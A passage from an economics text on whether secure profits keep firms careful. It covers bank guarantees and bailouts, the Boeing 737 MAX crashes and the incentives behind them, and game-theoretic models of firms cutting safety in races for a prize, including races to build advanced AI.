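A guarantee also makes a firm more profitable, because lenders who expect the government to repay them charge less interest. The firm keeps this saving only while it stays in business, so a guarantee can give its owners more to lose. The no-gambling condition becomes

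extra profit from gambling ≤ chance of disaster × chance that the owners then lose the firm × (discounted rents + discounted savings on interest).

Suppose the firm that earns 10 a year owes 100, and a guarantee cuts its interest rate by one percentage point. It now earns 11 a year, which raises the value of its future profits from 90 to 99. The table shows how the firm responds to a gamble that adds 4.7 this year and has a 5 percent chance of ruining the firm.

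| What everyone expects after a disaster | Value of future profits | Average loss from gambling | Does the firm gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 90 | 4.5 | Yes |
| The government repays the lenders, and the owners lose the firm | 99 | 4.95 | No |
| The government repays the lenders, and the owners have an even chance of keeping the firm | 99 | 2.5 | Yes |

The table assumes that lenders charge the same interest whether or not the firm gambles. If they could see the gamble in time, they would demand at least 5 more in interest to cover a 5 percent chance of losing their 100. A gamble that added 6 would then leave the firm at most 1 better off this year, so the firm would refuse it. With a guarantee, the lenders have no reason to raise their rate, so the firm compares 6 with 4.95 and gambles, even though its owners would lose everything in a disaster.

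A guarantee for lenders can make a bank more or less careful, depending on how well those lenders were watching it before. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) derives this from a model in which a bank can spend money on monitoring its loans to make repayment more likely. Some lenders see how much monitoring the bank does and adjust their interest rate. The others have to guess, so the bank can't get a better rate from them by monitoring more.

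The next table uses the numbers from their example, which they chose for convenience and don't intend as a realistic forecast.

| Share of lenders who can see the bank's risk | Chance that the loans succeed, no guarantee | Chance that the loans succeed, full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 61.5% |
| 38.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| All | 70% | 61.5% |

With a full guarantee, what lenders can see makes no difference. If nobody could monitor the bank anyway, the guarantee only lowers its cost of borrowing, so the bank keeps more of the proceeds from its loans and takes better care of them. But the guarantee removes a strong reason to be careful if the bank's lenders were all watching closely.

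A guarantee can easily fail to make a bank more careful. A bank with a guarantee has less reason to tell lenders about its risks, so it may become harder to monitor. It also has less reason to hold capital, since lenders no longer charge it a lower interest rate for doing so. When Cordella and colleagues let the bank choose its own capital, guarantees always made it borrow more, and in their simulations it always took more risk. A guarantee is therefore more likely to make a bank careful if regulators also stop it from running down its capital.

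Cordella and colleagues find that a rescue for shareholders or managers always worsens their incentives, because it insures them against a risk they control. They recommend that rescues wipe out the shareholders and replace the top managers.

### Rescue after bad luck only

Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003), in *Bank bailouts*, studied a government that promises in advance to rescue banks in trouble after a shock such as a severe recession. A bank that expects to survive such shocks has a more valuable future. They call this the value effect, and it can outweigh moral hazard if the promise covers only shocks the bank didn't cause.

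In an earlier example, the firm took the gamble that added 4 because a separate 20 percent chance of failing each year had cut the value of its future profits to about 26. If the government promises to save the firm from that separate risk but not from its own gambles, its future profits are again worth 90 and it turns the gamble down. If the promise covers every kind of failure and the owners always keep the firm, they lose nothing by taking the gamble, so the firm takes it.

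Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, make a similar argument about contagion, in which trouble at one bank brings down others. A bank gains little from being careful if other banks' failures are likely to ruin it anyway. Expecting a rescue that stops the contagion can therefore encourage caution, especially if the rescue leaves little profit for the rescued banks' owners.

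In practice, a government would struggle to tell a bank's bad luck from its bad choices. Risky loans tend to default during recessions, so a reckless bank can blame the economy. The bank might prefer loans that go bad only in a severe recession, when it expects help. The government also has to keep its word about letting reckless banks fail, which is hardest in a crisis, when another failure would do the most damage.

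### What a guarantee does to a bank's rivals

*Banks without parachutes* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) shows that banks without a guarantee take more risk because they have to compete with banks that have one.

Suppose depositors want to get back $103 on average for every $100 they deposit, and each bank has a 5 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing. A bank without a guarantee has to promise them $108.40. If the government would repay depositors in four out of five failures, a bank has to promise only $104.

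The bank with the guarantee uses it to attract more deposits, which raises the return depositors can demand from every bank. If they now want $104 on average, the other bank has to promise almost $109.50. In an earlier draft with the same title, Hakenes and Schnabel (2004) show that a bank makes up about half of such a loss by choosing loans that pay more if they succeed but are less likely to succeed. Their example is Japan's postal savings system, the world's biggest deposit taker at the time. It had an explicit state guarantee and tax exemptions, and the private banks competing with it had thin margins.

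The bank with the guarantee may become safer or riskier, depending on whether depositors could see its risks, as in the model of Cordella and colleagues. Its rivals become riskier in either case. A guarantee can therefore raise franchise value at the largest banks and lower it at the smaller ones.

### Tests that use expected support

Since nobody announces an implicit guarantee, researchers have to estimate how likely a rescue is. The rating agency Fitch published support ratings, its opinion of how likely each bank was to get outside help. In *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011) turned these ratings into probabilities, from 100 percent for the highest rating to zero for the lowest. They treated state-owned banks as certain to be rescued and unrated private banks as having no chance of rescue.

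They then calculated the share of each bank's competition that came from banks that could expect a rescue. If rivals with 30 percent of a country's bank assets were certain of rescue and rivals with another 20 percent had an even chance, the share would be 40 percent. A draft with the same title (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) covers more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries in 2003. Britain had no state-owned banks, but by this measure about 65 percent of its banking sector could expect a rescue.

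When this share was 10 percentage points higher, a bank's problem loans were higher by 0.56 percent of its assets, compared with an average of 2.8 percent. Its capital was 1.1 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9.3 percent of assets. Interest margins were also lower, as Hakenes and Schnabel's theory predicts.

Countries differ in many other ways that could explain this pattern, so comparisons between banks in the same country are more convincing. In those comparisons, having rivals with guarantees was still linked to more problem loans, but no longer clearly to less capital. The results also depended on countries such as Finland and the Netherlands, where a few banks dominated the market.

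Private banks did not take more risk when they could expect to be rescued themselves. Compared with private banks that had no chance of rescue, those certain of it had more capital and fewer problem loans, by 0.8 percent of assets. State-owned banks had more problem loans, by 1.7 percent of assets. The researchers suggest that private owners wanted to protect the extra profits a guarantee brought, while state-owned banks cared less about them. But problem loans in 2003 are a poor guide to losses in a severe crisis, when an implicit guarantee matters most.

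In *Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Werger studied 781 banks in 90 countries and found that those more likely to get government support had less capital, held more risky assets and relied more on short-term funding that could disappear before their assets paid off. Both studies found that banks take more risk when their competitors can expect support, but their results differ for banks that expect it for themselves.

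### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Both studies compare banks that may differ in ways other than the chance of a rescue. A German reform created a natural experiment by ending a guarantee for some banks and not others. Until 2001, German law required local governments to guarantee their savings banks, which could not technically become insolvent. Private banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. New debts kept some protection until July 2005, and debts from before the decision stayed protected permanently.

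Ending the guarantees could have made the savings banks more or less careful. They would have to pay more to borrow, which would reduce their future profits and, by Keeley's argument, tempt them to take more risk. But their lenders would also have a reason to watch them.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed 452 savings banks and nearly 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. They rated each customer with a credit score based on its profits, sales, debts and other items in its accounts. (The score is also called a Z-score, but it measures a borrower's health, not a bank's.)

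After the decision, the average borrower's score was 7.7 percent higher, which means less risk. A firm would have to raise its annual profit by almost 6 percent of its assets to improve its score that much through profit alone. The average loan was 17.5 percent smaller. Borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest relative to government bonds, even though they were safer.

The banks dropped some of their riskiest customers, but they tightened their standards most for new customers. Banks that had made the riskiest loans under the guarantee improved the most. The extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds also rose, from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points in the weeks after the decision, while it hardly changed for other banks' bonds.

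Germany went into recession in 2002, so borrowers were probably getting weaker. The researchers compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that never had the guarantee. The savings banks' typical distance from insolvency, measured by the bank Z-score, rose by about 65 percent, while the other banks' fell by nearly half.

The other banks' results don't fit Hakenes and Schnabel's theory well. Under that theory, ending the guarantees should have eased the pressure on the savings banks' rivals and made them safer. The recession may have hidden this effect, or borrowers that the savings banks turned away may have gone to the rivals.

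Each German savings bank has its own territory, so savings banks compete with private and cooperative banks but not with one another. They kept their territories after 2001, so a change in market structure among savings banks can't explain why they became more careful. The study also found riskier lending where a savings bank faced more local competition, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts. Competition and guarantees can therefore both increase risk.

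The result may not apply to a large private bank. The savings banks belonged to local governments, and state-owned banks were the exception in the study based on support ratings. Most of the savings banks were also small enough for a government to let fail. If a government said it would no longer rescue a giant bank, lenders might not believe it.

### What owners lost in 2023

A rescue can treat a bank's owners and lenders differently. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the American authorities protected all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. They did not protect the shareholders, and they removed the senior managers.

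In the same month, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, for 3 billion Swiss francs. The price was less than half the shares' market value on the last trading day before the deal. Regulators also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, while its depositors lost nothing.

These rescues left the owners with little or nothing, so they weaken the argument that a large bank's shareholders can count on keeping its future profits. Much of Credit Suisse's franchise survived, but it went to UBS. If owners expect the same treatment next time, they still have a reason to be careful.

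Depositors with large accounts at an American bank may now expect the government to protect them too, even if the bank is much smaller than the largest ones, so they have less reason to be careful. UBS became much larger when it took over Credit Suisse, the only other big Swiss bank, so the Swiss government might find it even harder to let UBS fail. A merger of this kind can increase both a bank's rents and the chance of a rescue. In *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking*, a background note for the OECD, Marques (2025) argues that competition can help by limiting the emergence of banks that are too big to fail.

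### Charging for the guarantee

A guarantee is most likely to remove a firm's caution if it protects owners and managers as well as lenders, and if its price doesn't rise with the firm's risk. A government that can't credibly refuse a rescue could still charge for one.

To discourage gambling, the charge has to rise with the risk the firm takes. Suppose the firm that owes 100 pays the government a flat fee of 1 a year. The fee cancels its savings on interest and reduces its future profits from 99 to 90, but does not make gambling more expensive. If the fee instead rises by 5 when the firm takes on a 5 percent chance of ruin, a gamble that would otherwise gain 4.7 loses money immediately. The firm refuses it even if its owners are certain to keep the firm after a disaster. This works only if the government can see the risk in time, and lenders face the same difficulty.

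German savings banks had always paid into regional funds that supported members in trouble. In December 2003, the banks announced that payments would depend on each bank's risk, and the funds gained the power to restructure a troubled bank. The credit scores of the banks' borrowers had already improved by then, and they improved further between 2004 and 2006. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler think the new rules may have contributed to the later improvement, but can't rule out that it was a delayed response to the loss of the guarantee.

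Governments rescue banks more often than other companies, but they have also saved large industrial firms, as Cordella and colleagues note. A government that needs a manufacturer's products can keep the factories running without saving the shareholders, for example by selling the business to new owners. Shareholders who expect to lose the company this way still have their rents to protect, however much the country depends on its products. That dependence gives them less reason to be careful if they expect public money that leaves them in charge.

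## Why a secure place in a two-firm market did not keep the Boeing 737 MAX safe

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. In the 2010s Boeing had orders for thousands of planes and stood to lose much of that business if one of them proved unsafe, so under the franchise-value hypothesis it should have been careful. Yet two almost new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down. Some Boeing employees had questioned that software before the crashes.

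Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using internal emails, company records and interviews with managers.

### What Boeing had to protect

A company that wants to build large airliners must spend billions of dollars over many years before it sells one. In 2011 the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that an all-new replacement for the 737 would cost even Boeing about $10 billion. The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier tried to enter the lower end of the market with its C Series jet, but handed control of the project to Airbus in 2018. Airlines also can't easily change suppliers, because they have to retrain pilots and mechanics and wait years for delivery.

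The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. By March 2017, when the FAA approved the plane, airlines had ordered more than 3,600. At Moody's estimate, those orders would bring Boeing $43 billion to $54 billion in profit. If Boeing delivered the planes evenly over seven years, that profit would have been worth about $30 billion to $38 billion in March 2017, at a discount rate of 10 percent. Some of it had to cover the cost of developing the plane, so the rent was smaller, but Boeing still had a lot to lose.

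Boeing also had enough cash to spend $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, according to figures from the economist William Lazonick that the House committee cites. But it depended heavily on the 737 because it was losing money on its other main program, the 787 Dreamliner.

### The race to answer the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably respond with an all-new plane towards the end of the decade.

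American Airlines had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive phoned Boeing's to warn that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Aboulafia estimated that this would cost only about $3 billion. In July American ordered 260 planes from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them with the new engines.

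Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous version, the 737 NG, to be able to fly the MAX without expensive training in a flight simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that computer-based training was enough and estimated that it would take about two hours.

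### Software that trusted one sensor

The new, larger engines had to sit higher and further forward on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS read the plane's angle to the oncoming air from only one of two sensors, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

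Boeing had several warnings before the plane entered service, according to the House committee:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".
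- In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In March 2016 managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what could go wrong. Hours later Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same plane the day before, but landed safely because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them how to cut power to the system. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded the MAX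 worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash criticized the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information for pilots, but also found failures by mechanics and the crew, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019). They noted that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong but followed industry guidelines.

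The Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to the faulty reading and the lack of suitable procedures or training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. American and French investigators published separate comments. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role in the accident. That dispute matters less for judging Boeing's incentives, because Boeing had left pilots to correct a system that most had never heard of.

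### The case for blaming rivalry

Boeing's leaders preferred an all-new plane until they were about to lose American Airlines' business. The hurry continued, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing also rejected an extra speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the plane's electronics and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of flight-test support and simulator work. Even at $200 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost about $2.6 million, less than a quarter of the profit on one MAX.

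The no-gambling condition assumes that a cautious firm keeps its future profits. But Boeing could lose its future profits by being cautious, because Airbus would win the orders while Boeing designed and tested a new plane. A large franchise value therefore gave Boeing a reason to hurry as well as to avoid a disaster.

Competition with Airbus can explain why Boeing wanted a cheap plane quickly, but not why nobody fixed MCAS. Airbus was competing for the same customers, and investigators have not traced any A320neo crash to a comparable design flaw. Boeing had also developed the 737 NG in the 1990s partly to compete with the original A320, without a similar failure.

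### The case for blaming protection

Supporters of the competition-stability view could argue that Boeing had too few rivals to fear a disaster. Airbus had already sold years of short-haul jet production, so an airline that cancelled a MAX order would have faced a long wait. In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded, the parent company of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. A large customer also has a reason to keep the weaker of only two suppliers in business.

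Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also stopped most air travel. Yet Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, reports 4,870 unfilled orders, more than eight years of work at 47 planes a month.

Boeing did lose sales to Airbus. Its deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. In 2025 Boeing delivered 600 and Airbus 793. Most of the 2019 drop came from the grounding, which stopped Boeing from delivering planes that airlines had already ordered.

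The two explanations are compatible because they apply at different times. Before an airline signs a contract, Boeing and Airbus compete hard on price, fuel use and delivery dates, which the airline can compare. A hidden design flaw usually becomes apparent only later, when the airline can't easily switch manufacturers.

More rivals might not have made the MAX safer, because airlines wanted some of the features that made it dangerous. Cheap training and a familiar cockpit saved them money, much as drivers benefited from lenient emissions tests. Unlike those drivers, airlines suffered when the product failed. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded planes. But the airlines hadn't recognized the danger when they chose the cheaper training, and neither had Boeing.

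### The case for blaming management and delegated checks

Many current and former employees told the House committee that Boeing had changed after it merged with the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, later said the intention was for Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

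Boeing rewarded managers for keeping to the schedule. It gave Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, restricted stock options after the plane's first flight in 2016. It also gave an award to the pilots who had developed the training that used no simulators. Teal had left the program before the first crash, as had its general manager and its chief technical pilot. Like the manager in the earlier example who expects to leave in three years, they could be rewarded for speed before its consequences appeared.

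However, Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. A longer horizon makes managers care more about a known danger, but it doesn't help with one that nobody has reported to them.

The FAA might have found the danger, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the slow response in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure". They depended on Boeing for their jobs, so they risked angering their employer if they were strict.

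A draft FAA review in early 2019 found that Boeing had followed the rules in certifying the MAX. Those rules let Boeing rely on assumptions about pilots that turned out to be wrong, so stricter enforcement alone would not have been enough.

Boeing had similar trouble with the 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after battery problems. Investigators found weak FAA oversight, mistaken safety assumptions by Boeing and failures by the employees who checked designs for the FAA. The 787 was an all-new plane, so the rush to re-engine the 737 can't be the only cause of these failures.

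The evidence best supports the view that competition's effect on safety depends on other conditions. Competition with Airbus made delay expensive for Boeing, and airlines' limited choice of aircraft protected its orders after the crashes. Weak outside checks and poor communication inside Boeing allowed the plane to enter service with a fault that was cheap to fix. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and activated only once in response to a faulty reading.

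### Was the loss large enough to deter Boeing?

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, mostly compensation for airlines and higher production costs.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Discount owed to Southwest if the FAA required simulator training | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Estimated saving from re-engining the 737 instead of designing a new plane | 7 |
| Boeing's estimate of what the crashes had cost by January 2020 | Nearly 19 |
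| Estimated profit on MAX planes ordered by March 2017, before discounting | 43 to 54 |
| Dividends and share buybacks, 2013 to 2019 | 60.5 |

If avoiding simulator training saved Boeing $0.4 billion, it was worth doing only if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about 2 percentage points. The saving may have been larger, because other airlines wanted cheap training too. If Boeing would otherwise have had to cut the price of all 3,600 planes by $1 million each, the saving would have been $3.6 billion and the limit about 19 points.

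In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. Leaving it unfixed therefore made no financial sense, even for a company that cared only about profit. The potential loss should have deterred Boeing, but its managers had badly underestimated how likely it was.

They also had reason to expect a smaller loss. Regulators had grounded the 787 for only about three months, and investors did not seem to think one MAX crash would do lasting damage. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 in early March 2019. After the second crash and the grounding, they fell to $355 by December. Boeing had about 560 million shares, so its market value fell by roughly $48 billion, though other news also affected the price.

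The judgment-proof problem doesn't explain what happened either. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that crude measure the 346 deaths represent a loss of about $3.5 billion, far less than the crashes cost Boeing. However, Boeing incurred most of its loss because regulators grounded the plane.

Boeing's conduct suggests another limit on franchise value, which is that a firm with a valuable product has a reason to play down a danger it has discovered, because admitting it could immediately reduce sales. Boeing had known since August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX planes, but it did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019, between the two crashes and after the FAA had completed its forecast, Boeing still argued that pilots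 needed only printed material about MCAS.

### The door plug and the criminal case

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and that four bolts were missing when the plane left. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and criticized the FAA's enforcement.

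By then Boeing knew how expensive a safety failure could be, so it is hard to argue that a larger or more obvious loss would have been enough to keep its planes safe. But the crashes and the pandemic had also raised its debt from about $14 billion at the end of 2018 to nearly $64 billion two years later, and many experienced workers had left. A shortage of money or skill could explain the missing bolts just as well as a lack of concern for future profits could.

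The criminal case cost Boeing much less than the grounding. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution in return for $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about the profit on 16 to 20 MAX planes.

In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent further violations of fraud law. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. The Justice Department then agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Prosecutors had charged only one Boeing employee, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

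### Making production depend on safety

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. At Moody's earlier estimate of profit per plane, building 38 planes a month instead of 47 would postpone $108 million to $135 million of profit each month. In the mines described earlier, a high margin on extra output made it expensive to stop for safety. The FAA's limit gives Boeing the opposite incentive, because it can increase production only after it satisfies the regulator.

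Before the crashes, the MAX factory was under pressure to produce planes faster. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, warned that this pressure was harming quality. He later testified that when the 737's general manager was told the military would stop production in such conditions, the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization".

By June 2026 Boeing was building between 42 and 47 MAX planes a month, according to Corry. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that slow wing production has since made it harder to stabilize production at 47. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver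 planes from a new production line.

Regulators have also taken much longer to approve the remaining versions of the plane. In early December 2026 the smallest, the MAX 7, was days away from its first delivery, according to *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Canada expected to approve the largest, the MAX 10, within weeks. Boeing had planned to introduce the MAX 10 in 2020.

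### How far one case can settle the argument

The MAX is a counterexample to the claim that large, fairly secure profits are enough to keep a firm careful. We can't tell from it whether Boeing would have been more careful with smaller profits or more rivals. The 1997 merger left the United States with one maker of large airliners instead of two, but it also brought in new managers, and Boeing's history alone can't show which change mattered more.

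The case is also well known because it went so badly. Boeing and Airbus dominated the market for the two decades before the crashes, when aviation safety improved significantly, as the House committee acknowledges. A fair test of the two-firm market would have to count that safety record as well as the two crashes.

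## When the prize comes from taking the risk

Boeing could have lost future profits by being more cautious, because Airbus would have won orders in the meantime. The problem is greater in a race for a single large prize, because the profits go to the first firm to finish and a cautious firm may never earn them.

Suppose two firms each have existing profits worth 90 and an even chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. Either can take a shortcut that raises its chance of winning to 60 percent if its rival doesn't take it too, but brings a 5 percent chance of later losing everything, including the prize. If neither takes the shortcut, each firm is worth 90 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 590. If one firm takes it, that firm is worth 0.95 × (90 + 0.6 × 1,000), or about 656, so it takes the shortcut. If its rival does the same, their chances are even again and each firm is worth only about 560.

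The firm's existing profits still discourage it from taking the shortcut, but it would refuse only if they were worth more than 1,400. With existing profits of only 90, it takes the shortcut for any prize above about 64. Mine operators face a milder version of this temptation when high metal prices make every hour of digging more valuable.

Market power can therefore have opposite effects on safety during and after a race. A more secure position gives the winner more to protect, but the prospect of it leads every firm to take more risk to win.

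### The first model of an AI race

Much of the work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

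score = capability − safety.

The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing to each other. If e is 1, losing to a team whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

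Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes winning less valuable. That cost matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it shrinks as the number of teams grows. More rivals leave each team with less to lose, much as they reduce a bank's franchise value. Each team then chooses

safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams),

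or full safety if this comes to more than 1. If maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is higher still, at 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so the risk is greatest when the race is close.

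Armstrong and colleagues found one situation in which more teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, only weak teams take risks. The more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

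### When a third rival helps

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race between two firms can be more dangerous than a race between three. Each firm in the model decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful, but loosening them past an unknown limit causes a catastrophe that hits every firm. If there is no catastrophe, the firm with the most powerful technology has the best chance of winning.

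Polborn sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and measures the prize, π, relative to it. Firms can keep to a given level of restraint only if

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ survival elasticity.

N is the number of firms, and α measures how strongly the contest favors the more powerful technology. The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when firms loosen their restraints by 1 percent. For example, the elasticity is 2 if loosening them by 1 percent cuts that chance by 2 percent, from 60 to 58.8 percent.

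The left side of the condition is the pull towards recklessness. The table shows it for two sizes of prize when α is 1.

| Number of firms | Pull when the prize is 0.5 | Pull when the prize is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.356 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.257 |

Adding a third firm weakens the pull if the prize is less than 1 and strengthens it if the prize is more than 1. For a larger prize π, the pull is strongest with about 1 + √(1 + π) firms, or about three firms for a prize of 4 and six for a prize of 24.

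Adding rivals affects a firm's incentive to take risks in two opposing ways. A slightly more powerful technology is less likely to beat all the rivals, so the firm gains less by loosening its restraints. But the firm also has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe, as the franchise-value hypothesis would suggest. If the prize is small, this second effect hardly matters, because most of the loss comes from the catastrophe itself.

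A firm with a π of 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. But in a disaster that its owners would survive, a firm can lose no more than it is worth. A firm worth $1 billion that competes for a $4 billion prize has a π of 4, however much harm it might do outsiders. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, and it makes a third rival more likely to be harmful.

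The size of the prize matters more than the number of rivals. In Polborn's simplest example, the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to how much firms loosen their restraints. If α is 3 and there are two firms, that chance is 23 percent when the prize is 0.5 and 50 percent when the prize is 4. Adding a third firm lowers the first figure to 22 percent and raises the second to 53 percent.

Even with the smaller prize, firms take risks that leave them all worse off. If two firms competing for a prize of 0.5 both kept their technology almost completely safe, each would have an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Instead, each ends up with an expected payoff of about −0.04, slightly worse than losing the race for certain.

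The comparison between two and three firms also assumes that the most eager firm wants the prize equally in both cases. That firm determines how dangerous the race is, because the others gain nothing by being safer than their most reckless rival. An entrant that wanted the prize more than any existing firm could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the prize were small.

Polborn compares markets with different numbers of firms using only the safest outcome possible in each. Complete recklessness is always possible too, because no firm can prevent a catastrophe on its own once its rivals are reckless. If α is large enough, complete recklessness is the only possible outcome.

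### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Polborn and two colleagues later reached a less favorable conclusion about additional firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole devotes more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

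When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

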